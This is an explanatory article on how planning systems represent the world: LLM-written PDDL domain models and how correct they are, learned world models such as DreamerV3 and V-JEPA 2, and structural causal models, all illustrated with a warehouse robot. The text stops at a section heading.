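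A domain model has no terms for some events. If it has no term for people, nobody can write the rule "never enter room D while a person is in it", and the planner will route the robot through a crowded room D if that is the shortest way. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) describes an approach to a milder version of this problem, which includes giving users feedback when they ask for something the domain model has no terms for.

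A planner can also take any action that the rules don't forbid. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, found that their household planner sometimes put a knife on top of the toaster when it didn't need the knife. The plan was valid and physically possible, but few people would have predicted it from the rules. Plans written by a language model rarely included such actions, but most of those plans didn't work.

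### Rules with more than one outcome

None of this requires an action to have a single outcome. PPDDL, an extension of PDDL from 2004, lets an author attach probabilities to effects. If the robot catches a wheel on the door frame in two of every hundred trips, the effect of driving becomes:

```
:effect (probabilistic
          0.98 (and (robot-in ?to) (not (robot-in ?from)))
          0.02 (and (stuck-in ?d)  (not (robot-in ?from))))
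```

A fixed list of actions is then not enough, because the next step depends on the result of the last one. The planner has to produce a policy, such as "if stuck, back out and try again". A robot that has to pass three doors and can't recover from getting stuck will get through all of them with probability 0.98³, or about 94%. If it can back out and make up to three attempts at each door, and the attempts are independent, it will fail at a given door about 8 times in a million.

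Another variant lists the possible outcomes without probabilities, and the planner looks for a policy that reaches the goal whichever outcome occurs. For the door, no policy can guarantee success within ten attempts, because the wheel could catch every time. The best available policy always leaves a way to reach the goal, and will eventually reach it unless the wheel keeps catching forever.

So a domain model can be completely explicit without being deterministic. Anyone can read the rule above, but still can't predict whether the wheel will catch on the next trip. The model could still be used to rule out some behaviour. If the lists of outcomes are complete, and no listed outcome of any action in the policy puts the robot in room D, the robot will never enter room D.

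### Asking a language model to write the rules

Writing these rules takes time and expertise, and since about 2023 researchers have tried to get language models to do it. Most of this work covers only deterministic rules.

Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short description of each action in three domains (household chores, parcel delivery and changing tyres). GPT-4 wrote the PDDL for one action at a time, keeping a list of the terms it had introduced so that it could use them in later actions. Then it went through all the actions again with the full list, because a term from a later action, such as "can be opened", sometimes showed that an earlier action lacked a precondition.

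Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in the resulting 41 actions. Three were syntax errors, and the other 56 were factual errors, mostly missing preconditions and effects. For example, the rule for picking up an object from a piece of furniture didn't require that nothing was stacked on top of the object, even though GPT-4 had the term it needed from another action. The students explained each mistake in ordinary English, and GPT-4 fixed all 56 factual errors after 59 messages.

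With the corrected rules, the planner Fast Downward solved 95% of the household tasks and all of the delivery tasks. The remaining household tasks failed because their goals were mistranslated, not because the rules were wrong. When GPT-4 had to write the plans itself, it solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the delivery tasks. The planner's result was impressive for 2023, but people had found the factual errors in the rules, and most later work tries to do without that human help.

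### Three standards for a correct model

Without an expert, somebody has to decide what counts as a correct model. The weakest standard is that the file *parses*, meaning a planner can read it. A stronger one is that it *yields plans*. The strongest is that it is *equivalent* to the true rules, meaning it allows exactly the same sequences of actions.

A draft of the warehouse rules that leaves out the condition about locks still parses. It also yields plans more easily than the true rules do, because it lets the robot drive through every door. For the problem above, the planner would return "drive to B, lift crate 12", and the draft's own validator would accept that plan, but the real robot would stop at door 3.

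Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, measured how far apart these standards can be. They gave models the rules and asked them to translate descriptions into PDDL problem files, which state the starting facts and the goal. They counted two files as equivalent if renaming could turn one into the other, after adding to each goal every fact that must be true whenever that goal is reached. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the gap is still a good reason to ask which standard a newer result used.

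Researchers who have the true rules can also test a draft by running its plans under the true rules and the true rules' plans under the draft. *SPAR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 30 domains about drones, with tasks such as watering plants and inspecting equipment. Its best method produced a plan for 95.19% of 270 problems. The true rules' plans consistently scored higher under the drafts than the drafts' plans did under the true rules. This would be expected if the drafts were too permissive, like the warehouse rules without locks, because a draft with missing preconditions accepts every correct plan and some impossible ones.

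### Letting planners correct the drafts

*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human experts with a series of automatic checks. The framework starts with each action's name, its parameters and a brief description of what it changes. A language parser extracts simple relations such as "robot, at, room", and two dictionaries of word meanings add detail. The language model then drafts the actions one by one. After each draft, a program checks the syntax and a language model looks for inconsistencies, such as separate terms for "tile clear" and "tile free". Each action goes through up to three rounds of these checks.

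Next, two or more planners try to solve one sample problem with the complete set of rules. If any of them finds a plan, the process ends. If they all fail, a language-model agent studies each planner's errors, the agents debate what went wrong, and another agent turns the result into instructions for a new draft. Without changing the rules further, Liu and colleagues then tested them on ten new problems in each of ten domains from planning competitions. They ran the whole experiment three times.

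| Method | DeepSeek-v4-flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| One draft, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Three reasoned drafts and a majority vote | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Three rounds of self-criticism | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| The full framework | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The figures are the average share of problems for which a planner found a plan. Most of the improvement over a single draft came from asking the model to reason first. The framework solved every problem in nine of the ten domains with both models. In the tenth, Barman, in which a robot bartender mixes drinks, it solved 47% of the problems with one model and 33% with the other, while every other method solved none.

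These scores use the middle standard, since Liu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if a planner found a plan under the *generated* rules. The planner feedback in the correction loop has the same weakness. It flags an error only when no plan is found, so it can lead the model to remove a precondition that blocks the goal, but it can't reveal a missing precondition.

Liu and colleagues answer part of this objection by also measuring how many of the true preconditions and effects their drafts contained, which was 97% to 99% on average. But in Miconic, a domain about a lift that carries passengers, the DeepSeek drafts contained only 93% of the true preconditions and still "solved" every problem. In Barman, which has 109 preconditions and effects, GPT-5-mini missed about 8, and a planner found plans for only a third of the problems. Which preconditions and effects are missing matters more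 than how many, and a draft can score high on solved problems and still have omissions.

### Plans tested against the true rules

Laule and colleagues used a harder test in August 2026. Their system, PDDLCoder, is an agent that writes and edits both PDDL files from a plain description, with a syntax checker and a planner as tools. It can also ask a second language model to check the plan for steps that make no sense. That model sees the description and the plan but not the PDDL, so a mistake in the agent's rules can't affect its check. Once the agent finishes, a program carries out the plan under the true rules, which the agent never sees.

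The test had 106 problems from four domains. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, every file parsed and the planner found plans for 104 problems. Of these plans, 95 worked, solving 89.6% of the 106 problems, and 9 failed. All 104 were valid under the rules the agent had written, but that guarantee doesn't ensure that a plan will work, because the rules may be wrong. A few of the failures may be due to a further step, in which a language model translates each plan into the test environment's action names. That step preserved correct plans 98.1% of the time.

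Without the second model's criticism, the number of working plans fell from 95 to 73. The success rate fell most in a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, from 93% to 40%, because the drafts often let the robot take a ring from underneath another one. GPT-4 had left out nearly the same precondition in 2023.

The choice of language model mattered even more. The same system solved 65 problems with Gemma 4 31b and none with Llama 4 Scout, which rarely produced a file that parsed. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 74.5% of the problems by writing the plans directly, without a domain model. The advantage of explicit rules over direct planning is therefore much smaller than it was in 2023. However, direct planning with step-by-step reasoning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects. Laule and colleagues ran each combination once, so small differences between methods may be noise.

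### Searching for better feedback

The closest that recent work comes to testing equivalence is Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, from April. They scored each draft on plans in both directions:

score = ½ × (share of true plans that work in the draft + share of the draft's plans that work under the true rules)

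Every true plan works in the warehouse draft without locks, so the first share is 1. If 4 of every 10 plans from the draft go through a locked door, the second share is 0.6 and the score is 0.8. A draft with too many preconditions would instead have a first share below 1 and a second share of 1.

Oswald and colleagues gave the language model two kinds of feedback. One was VAL's error message when a plan known to be correct failed in the draft. The other used *landmarks*, sets of actions from which every correct plan must include at least one. "Unlock door 3 or unlock door 5" would be a landmark if those doors were the only ways into room B. If the draft led to a plan that used neither action, the language model received the plan and the landmark and had to revise the rules. Landmark feedback can expose a missing precondition, unlike the planners' failures in Liu and colleagues' framework.

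Several messages are often available at once, and a revision that fixes one problem may cause another, so the system can treat the drafts as a tree. It picks the most promising draft, based on how many correct plans the draft still rejects and how deep it is in the tree. It then writes several revisions of that draft, each responding to a different message, and picks again from all the drafts so far. It stops when a draft accepts all the sample plans, or after 15 expansions.

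They tested three language models on eight domains, with 20 runs of each method in each domain. For GPT-5-mini, the average score rose from 54% with no feedback to 71% with both kinds of feedback and search. This combination was the only method to reach a perfect score at least once in every domain, but only 34 of its 160 runs were perfect, against 17 with no feedback. A much simpler method, which gave the model one randomly chosen landmark message at a time, had 35 perfect runs and the same average, though it had no perfect run in one of the eight domains.

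Success "at least once" is also of limited use in practice, because Oswald and colleagues needed the true rules to tell which runs were perfect. A warehouse engineer with 20 drafts and no true rules would probably have to read the drafts to find the good ones. Even a perfect score doesn't quite show that a draft is equivalent to the true rules, because it covers at most 100 plans for each of five problems.

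Both this study and the one by Liu and colleagues include Miconic. In the November framework, GPT-5-mini's drafts yielded plans for every Miconic problem. In the April study, the same model reached a perfect two-way score in at most 10 of 20 runs, and in only 3 with the full search. The descriptions and methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but the stricter standard probably explains some of the gap.

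### Domain models in software design

In software design, a domain model has no update rule that a validator could replay, so mistakes are harder to catch. *Automating Domain-Driven Design* (Eisenreich, Jusic and Wagner, 2026) divides the work of designing one into five prompts. The first produces a glossary, and the second a timeline of business events. The third splits the business into *bounded contexts*, areas where each word has one meaning. The fourth defines *aggregates*, groups of objects that have to change together to keep a rule intact, like a consignment and its crates when the consignment is under a customs hold. The fifth produces a technical architecture.

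An expert at FTAPI, a German secure file transfer software company, ran the prompts with Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 and answered the models' questions. Three of the company's software architects then judged the results for two products. The company had already redesigned one of the products by hand, so the architects could compare the models' results with that redesign.

The architects found the glossary very valuable and thought the timeline captured the main events, though it missed some they dealt with every day. They disagreed with some of the contexts. Claude, for instance, had separated access control from user identity, and one architect wondered "what would be the point of dividing it up". The prompt included an instruction to question contexts that seemed too large, but none to merge small ones. Some of the aggregates were sensible, but they didn't fit the existing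 product well, and the architecture was too shallow to be of much use.

Eisenreich and colleagues presume that small errors accumulated from step to step until the fourth was no longer usable. This is plausible, because the aggregates had to fit inside contexts the architects had already questioned. They also suggest that the conversation may have grown too long for the models to use all of it. The study can't separate the two explanations. It would have helped to run the fourth prompt on contexts the architects had corrected, both in a fresh conversation and in the old one.

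Practitioners can be harsher. The software architect Vaughn Vernon, who has written several books on domain-driven design, had used coding agents for more than a year by May 2026. Vernon called the domain models they generate "rarely better than unacceptable" in the summary of a talk, *This Is Your Agent on Domain-Driven Design* (2026). Even with detailed guidance, the agents soon went back to writing programs that only create, read, update and delete records. In a warehouse program of that kind, "customs hold" would be a field that any part of the code could overwrite, and no rule would keep the consignment in the building.

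Vernon blames a lack of well-designed domain models in public training data. This is one expert's experience, not a measured result, but the planning results give it some support. In the April study, GPT-5-mini without feedback scored 80% and 72% on two classic domains that textbooks and websites have covered for decades, and 40% and 42% on the two that Oswald and colleagues list as absent from the models' training data. This evidence is far from conclusive, because the new domains also had actions with more parameters, and GPT-5-mini's lowest score, 19%, was on a version of Pac-Man that had been public all along.

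## How a learned world model predicts and plans

A planner with a domain model starts from a list of facts and looks up what each action would change. A robot with a learned world model starts from a camera image, and what it has learned about the effects of its actions is stored in millions or billions of weights. Suppose the warehouse robot has to push a tall, narrow crate up to the wall of room B without knocking it over.

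### From a camera image to an action

The robot first compresses the image. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes PlaNet, a system that received images of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers per image. An *encoder* network turns these into a much shorter list, the latent state. One image can't show whether the crate is already rocking, so the network also uses a memory of earlier images and actions.

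The planner then proposes a sequence of actions, such as three gentle pushes near the base. The model predicts the latent state after the first push, then uses that prediction to predict the state after the second, and so on. It can produce thousands of these rollouts without generating any pictures. The planner scores each rollout, either by adding up the rewards the model predicts or by measuring how close the last latent state is to the latent state of a goal picture.

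The robot carries out only the first push of the best sequence, then takes a new image and repeats the procedure. Control engineers call this *model-predictive control*. If the crate slides less far than the model predicted, the next plan starts from the crate's actual position, so errors have less time to build up.

### One answer for two futures

A push near the top might tip the crate over, and whether it falls left or right may depend on bumps in the floor that the camera can't show. Write −1 for a fall to the left and +1 for a fall to the right, each with probability ½. Suppose the model has to give a single number m, and training minimises its squared error. The average error is

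½(m + 1)² + ½(m − 1)² = m² + 1,

which is smallest when m = 0. The model therefore predicts a crate that falls neither way, which never happens. If its output is pixels, the average is a blur of two half-transparent crates.

This error is worse than an ordinary mistake when the model is used for planning. The goal is an upright crate, so the hard push gets an excellent score, and the planner may choose it over a gentle push that would actually keep the crate upright. Hafner and colleagues wrote in the PlaNet paper that purely deterministic predictions can't capture several possible futures, and that a planner can easily exploit the inaccuracies in those predictions.

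Some models minimise the absolute error instead. If the crate falls left 60% of the time, the best single answer is −1, so the model always predicts a fall to the left and is wrong 40% of the time. (With squared error, the best answer would be −0.2.) Here −1 is a real outcome, but absolute error can also produce an impossible one when the state contains several numbers. Suppose three numbers record whether the crate fell left, right or forwards, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and all three falls are equally likely. Each number is 0 two times out of three, so the best answer is 0, 0, 0, and the model again predicts an upright crate.

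### The recurrent state-space model

PlaNet deals with this by drawing part of the next state at random. Its design, the *recurrent state-space model*, is also the basis of DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. In DreamerV3 the equations are:

```
memory:        h(t) = f( h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1) )
encoder:       z(t) ~ q( z(t) | h(t), x(t) )
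predictor:     ẑ(t) ~ p( ẑ(t) | h(t) )
reward:        r̂(t) ~ p( r̂(t) | h(t), z(t) )
continuation:  ĉ(t) ~ p( ĉ(t) | h(t), z(t) )
decoder:       x̂(t) ~ p( x̂(t) | h(t), z(t) )
```

Here x is the image, a is the action, r is the reward, and c is a flag for whether the task continues. A hat marks a prediction, and "~" means "drawn at random from".

The model updates the memory h without a new random draw. The memory keeps information over many steps, such as the fact that door 3 didn't open a minute ago. A purely random state could in theory keep this information too, if the randomness of some of its numbers were set to zero, but training may not find that solution. In the PlaNet experiments, planning worked well only when the model had both the memory and a random part.

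The model draws z at random from a set of probabilities. When a real image arrives, the encoder uses it to set those probabilities, and the sampled z records what the image showed. A rollout has no images, so the predictor sets the probabilities from the memory alone. After the hard push, "left" and "right" would each have a probability of about one half, so one rollout might draw "left" and another "right". Because z feeds into the next h, the crate can stay on the drawn side for the rest of that rollout.

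A planner could average the score of a push over many rollouts. PlaNet samples only one rollout for each action sequence, because Hafner and colleagues found that sufficient and preferred to use the computing time to try more sequences. As a result, a risky push can get a good score from one lucky rollout.

### How the training loss works

DreamerV3 trains all these networks together on recorded experience. The loss at each step has three parts:

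loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss is low when the decoder can rebuild the image from h and z, and when the predicted reward and continuation match the recorded ones. This forces the latent state to carry information about the scene. The other two parts compare the encoder's probabilities q, which use the image, with the predictor's probabilities p, which don't:

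dynamics loss = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

representation loss = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q(i) ln(q(i)/p(i)) is a standard measure of how far p is from q, and "sg" means that training treats the quantity inside as fixed. The dynamics loss therefore adjusts the predictor to match the encoder. The representation loss adjusts the encoder to make its output easier to predict, but this loss has a tenth of the weight.

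Minimising KL favours probabilities that match how often each outcome occurs, as the crate example shows. DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into both q and p, so with two outcomes neither probability can fall below 0.5%. Suppose the crate falls left and right equally often. If the predictor gives each side 50%, KL is about 0.66 whichever way the crate falls. If it gives "left" 99.5%, KL is 0 when the crate falls left and about 5.2 when it falls right, an average of 2.6.

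Taking the maximum with 1 stops a term from affecting training once the mismatch is small. Otherwise the encoder could reduce the mismatch by leaving out most of what the image showed, since a description with little detail is easy to predict.

Hafner and colleagues added the 1% mix to prevent spikes in the loss, and they note that it also keeps the two distributions from ever becoming deterministic. So even in a perfectly regular warehouse, two rollouts from the same state could differ, though reusing a rollout's random seed would reproduce it.

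### Predicting representations instead of images

During training, DreamerV3 has to reconstruct every image, including the parts irrelevant to the task. LeCun proposed dropping this requirement. In a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, a network learns to predict the representation of what comes next without reconstructing the pixels.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind at Meta in two stages. The first stage used more than a million hours of video and no action data. The researchers hid patches of each video clip. An encoder processed the visible parts, and a predictor used its output to predict the representations of the hidden parts. A second encoder, whose weights were a running average of the first one's, processed the complete clip to produce the targets. The loss was the absolute difference between prediction and target.

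A model can predict perfectly if its encoder outputs the same numbers for every image, but as Zhu points out, such an encoder is useless for choosing actions. Researchers call this *collapse*, and the running average is one of the measures that prevent it in V-JEPA 2.

In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-weight predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. This predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, also receives the arm's position and actions, which makes it a world model in the narrow sense. It makes no random draws, so it outputs a single prediction for each action.

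Assran and colleagues argue that a JEPA learns to represent the predictable aspects of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, and to ignore unpredictable ones, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. This avoids the averaging problem for details that don't matter. But the direction the crate falls matters and is unpredictable. If the encoder represents it, the predictor must output one prediction for two possible futures, and that prediction may mix latent numbers from both. The mixture might represent an upright crate, or it might not correspond to any scene.

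*VJEPA* (2026) predicts an explicit probability distribution over future latent states instead of a single answer. (The V stands for "variational" here and for "video" in V-JEPA 2.) According to the review *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), VJEPA has so far had only theoretical and toy-scale tests.

The largest JEPA predictor to date still gives one answer. For *RoboJEPA*, published in October 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot. Using only the models with up to 2 billion weights, they fitted a formula for the prediction error as a function of the training compute C:

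error = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

On recordings of a real arm, the formula predicted the two larger models' errors, which were above 0.2, to within about 0.0006. Engineers can therefore estimate a bigger model's average accuracy before training it, but they can't tell which of its predictions will be wrong.

E is the error that would remain however much compute Zholus and colleagues used. When a model predicts a single outcome, some of that error presumably comes from events that could have turned out differently. But E fell when they trained the models on longer rollouts, so chance can't explain all of it.

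### Generating video in response to actions

Interactive video models, such as Google's Genie 3, instead generate the pictures themselves. According to Google's *Project Genie*, Genie 3 generates the path ahead as the user moves. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds* reports that the model produces 24 frames a second, each based on up to a minute of earlier material. On 18 November 2026, Rivas and Kumar announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that Google was opening Genie 3's successor to subscribers, with real-time audio and editing.

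Dreamer 4 is a related system with a published design. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, replaced the recurrent state-space model with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which generates each frame from noise. During training, the network receives a mixture

(1 − τ) × noise + τ × frame,

with τ between 0 and 1, and has to recover the clean frame. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four steps, using the earlier frames and the player's actions as a guide.

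The randomness comes from the noise. At the start, the mixture is mostly noise and the best guess is close to an average of the data, so the averaging problem is still there. But each step removes only part of the noise. If what remains looks slightly more like a crate on its left side, the next guess looks even more like one, and the finished frame shows one fallen crate. Different noise could produce a crate on its right side.

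Dreamer 4 uses only the last 9.6 seconds of frames, which is much longer than in earlier Minecraft models but short for a warehouse. If the robot turned away from the crate for a minute, the model would have no record of which way the crate had fallen.

### Searching for actions or training a policy

V-JEPA 2-AC searches for actions using the *cross-entropy method*, which PlaNet also uses. In the main comparison, the planner drew 800 random candidate actions from a bell curve, predicted the result of each, and compared each prediction with the latent state of a goal picture. It then fitted a new bell curve to the candidates whose predictions were closest to the goal and drew again. After ten rounds, the robot arm carried out the average action of the final curve.

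The model's predictions are deterministic but its planner isn't, so the arm may move slightly differently in two identical situations unless somebody fixes the random seed. Averaging the best candidate plans can also cause problems. If half of them pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, their average leads straight into the pillar, although later rounds often settle on one side.

The alternative is to train a policy inside the model's rollouts, which researchers call learning "in imagination". DreamerV3 starts from states in its recorded experience and produces rollouts of 16 steps. One network, the *actor*, chooses the actions, and another, the *critic*, estimates the rewards that would follow, including those after the rollout ends. The target return for each step is

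R(t) = r(t) + γ c(t) [(1 − λ) v(t) + λ R(t+1)],

where v is the critic's estimate and λ sets the balance between that estimate and the rest of the rollout. The factor γ = 0.997 discounts later rewards, so a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about 5% of its value. Training makes an action more likely if its return was higher than the critic's estimate, with a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it doesn't search. It draws an action from the actor's probabilities.

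These rollouts depend on the world model's training data. Half of Dreamer 4's training clips showed players completing one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues used these clips to train the policy but not the world model's predictions, so that the predicted futures would not be too optimistic.

Search lets an operator change the task without retraining, by supplying a new goal picture. It also gives a predicted outcome for each action, which a program can log and later compare with what happened. The main drawback is speed. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. A trained policy can respond much faster, but it doesn't need a prediction to act, so there may be no prediction to log. Unnoticed errors in the world model may also have shaped the policy's behaviour during training.

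Some recent systems blur this distinction by training a predictor and an action network together. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) trains both on top of a frozen video encoder to test whether a robot policy can benefit from prediction without a complete video generator.

### Results in Minecraft and on robot arms

DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with a single set of training settings. It was also the first system to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data, learning instead by playing the game. Collecting diamonds requires a long series of steps, such as finding iron and making tools.

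Dreamer 4 learned the same task from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practising in the game. It then played 1,000 one-hour test games, with prompts that led it through the intermediate tasks. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of these games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it obtained diamonds in 0.7%. A policy that only imitated the players, built on Google's Gemma 3 model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

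Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model separately from the policy. A player tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall, inside the game each model generated. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, compared with five in the best earlier model, which tended to add large structures the player hadn't built. Dreamer 4 still made mistakes in the player's inventory, where items sometimes changed over time.

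V-JEPA 2-AC controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. When it only had to grasp the object, it succeeded in 65% of trials with the cup and 25% with the box. It's odd that the longer task had the higher score. These figures are rough, because there were ten trials per object in each laboratory. Assran and colleagues supplied two intermediate goal pictures for the longer task, and they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Moving the camera could therefore change the same model's behaviour.

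RoboJEPA had to manage with a single picture of the final state. Zholus and colleagues compared it with two policies that turn camera images and written instructions directly into actions:

| System | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

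The systems received different training and different kinds of instruction, so the table doesn't show which approach is better. It does show that a system doesn't always fail most often on the hardest task. π0.5 did best on the hardest task but never succeeded at lifting, perhaps because its training data rarely included the word "lift". RoboJEPA can't have this problem, since it takes no text. Its success rate fell as the tasks got harder, which makes its failures easier to plan for, but it still succeeded only 27% of the time at moving an object from one place to another.

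### Pixels or latent states

The best-known evidence for predicting latent states comes from V-JEPA 2. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, to the same robot arm they used with V-JEPA 2-AC, and used the same planning procedure for both. Planning each action took 4 minutes with Cosmos, at 80 candidates per round, and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, at 800 candidates per round, which makes V-JEPA 2-AC about 150 times faster per candidate. With Cosmos, the arm reached a target position in 80% of trials but never picked up an object and placed it.

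This large difference may have little to do with pixels. The Cosmos model had 7 billion weights, while V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor had 300 million. Cosmos also generates in a compressed latent space, as Dreamer 4 does, and only then converts the result to pixels. Assran and colleagues, who developed V-JEPA 2, knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so other researchers might get better results with it.

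One argument for reconstruction is that a network trained to rebuild an image has to keep the crate in its representation, whereas a JEPA encoder might keep whatever is easy to predict and lose something the robot needs. PlaNet had a decoder for this reason, although its planner never used it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees with LeCun that perfect pixels shouldn't be the goal, but values reconstruction as a way to trace what a compressed representation has lost. It says only testing can settle how much this matters. Dreamer 4 is the best evidence for reconstruction, since its model was accurate enough to train a policy without any practice in the actual environment. For robots, however, Hafner and colleagues reported only examples of people steering a simulated arm.

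Reconstruction also gives people images to inspect, although these can mislead. Zholus and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn RoboJEPA's latent states into video. The latent states cover only one frame in four, so the decoder has to fill in the three in between. If such a video shows a crate sliding smoothly to the wall, the smooth motion might have come from the decoder rather than from the latent states, which are all the planner used.

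A fairer test would train both kinds of model on the same recordings, with the same number of weights, and run them on the same robot. It should include tasks with more than one likely outcome, like the tipping crate, because V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA predict a single outcome, while Cosmos and Dreamer 4 sample from many. Because of this difference, a comparison between the two groups can't separate the effect of predicting pixels from the effect of allowing for several futures.

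## Causal models, and proofs about what capable agents must have learned

A *causal model* represents what would change if somebody intervened to set a variable, as well as what tends to occur together. For example, warehouse staff put warning signs where the floor is wet, so a robot slips more often in aisles with signs. A model that has learned only this correlation can predict slips very well, but it won't help prevent them, because taking a sign away doesn't dry the floor.

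The standard version is the *structural causal model*, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define it as a set of variables, each of which is a deterministic function of its causes and a noise term:

variable = f(its causes, its noise)

The model also gives the probabilities of the noise values, and no variable may cause itself, even indirectly. All the randomness comes from the noise, so anyone who knew every noise value could calculate every other variable, much as a fixed random seed makes a rollout repeatable.

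For the aisles of the warehouse, a model might have three variables, with u1, u2 and u3 as independent random numbers between 0 and 1:

```
wet  = yes  if u1 < 0.1
sign = yes  if wet and u2 < 0.9
slip = yes  if u3 < 0.2 (wet floor) or u3 < 0.01 (dry floor)
```

One aisle in ten is wet, and staff put signs in nine out of ten wet aisles. The robot ignores the signs. It slips 20% of the time when it crosses a wet floor and 1% of the time when it crosses a dry one.

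### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

A *prediction* uses what tends to occur together. The robot slips on 20% of its trips past a sign and on 1.2% of its trips through aisles without one, so signs predict slips well. The wet floor is a *confounder*, a common cause of the signs and the slips.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. If a manager removes every sign, the model replaces the rule for signs with "sign = no" and leaves the other two rules alone. Pearl writes this as do(sign = no). The robot then slips on 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 2.9% of trips. It would also slip on 2.9% of trips if the manager put a sign in every aisle. (If the robot slowed down at signs, the rule for slips would have to include them, and removing signs would cause accidents.)

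A *counterfactual* is about how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different. Suppose the robot slipped on a wet floor yesterday. Would it have slipped if the floor had been dry? To answer this, we keep the noise from that trip and change only the floor. The slip shows that u3 was below 0.2, and a slip on a dry floor requires u3 below 0.01, so the probability that the robot would still have slipped is 0.01/0.2, or 5%.

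That answer depends on a detail nobody can check, because no single trip can take place on a floor that is both wet and dry. If the robot slipped on dry floors when u3 was *above* 0.99, every prediction and the result of every intervention would be the same, but the counterfactual probability would be zero. *Structural causal models*, a chapter of course notes from Oxford's statistics department, describes the related criticism that the framework can rely on assumptions about alternative worlds that no experiment could test. The chapter adds that most causal inference doesn't need such assumptions.

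### When a learned transition function can be trusted about actions

A robot that plans needs to predict the effects of interventions, because it will choose the action itself. But P(s′ | s, a), estimated from recordings, only measures how often s′ followed when somebody took action a in state s. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from the probability of s′ if the robot were *made* to take action a, and notes that recordings generally can't determine the second probability when hidden factors influence both the action and the next state.

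The two probabilities agree if the robot tried the actions itself and the model has all the information the robot used to choose them. DreamerV3 comes close to meeting these conditions because it collects its own experience. It draws each action at random, with probabilities that depend on its latent state, so nothing outside that state can influence both the choice and the result. The agreement covers only the actions it tried, in situations like those it met.

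*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives two small examples of how recordings of someone else can mislead. In a warehouse version of the first, every recorded driver steers round a puddle. The recordings would be identical whether driving through it was harmless or ruined the motor.

In the second, the drivers try both actions. They go fast when they see that the aisle ahead is clear and slowly when it isn't, but the recordings don't include what they saw. Half the trips are fast and on time, and the other half are slow and late. A robot that always goes fast will always be on time if speed makes the difference, but only half the time if all that matters is whether the aisle is clear. More recordings of the same drivers won't show which explanation is right.

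We can still work out a worst case. Half of all trips were fast and on time, so a robot that always goes fast will be on time on at least half of its trips, whatever the hidden cause. *Counterfactual Rollouts* applies this idea to whole sequences of actions. It calculates a lower limit on the chance of reaching a goal by using the least favourable transition function that fits the recordings.

*AnyGoal* (2026) points out that a model may also learn to ignore the action when the demonstrators nearly always do the same thing in a given situation. If every driver turns left at a pillar, a network can fit the recordings perfectly by predicting a left turn whatever action it receives. A planner that uses this model to test a right turn will get a prediction of a left turn.

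Passive video usually has no record of actions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes models that try to infer the missing information as a "latent action", a variable for whatever change somebody seems to have made. However, if a crate falls left in half the clips, workers may have pushed it left half the time, or it may have fallen at random. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) finds that recordings of people with different habits can distinguish these explanations, because the people's choices differ while the physics stays the same. A small amount of data with labelled actions can then be used to match each inferred action to a real one.

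*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) concludes that world models need data that includes interventions, not just more video. V-JEPA 2 is consistent with this, because it could predict the results of a robot's actions only after its second stage of training, on recordings that included the actions.

### Where a domain model's rules fit in

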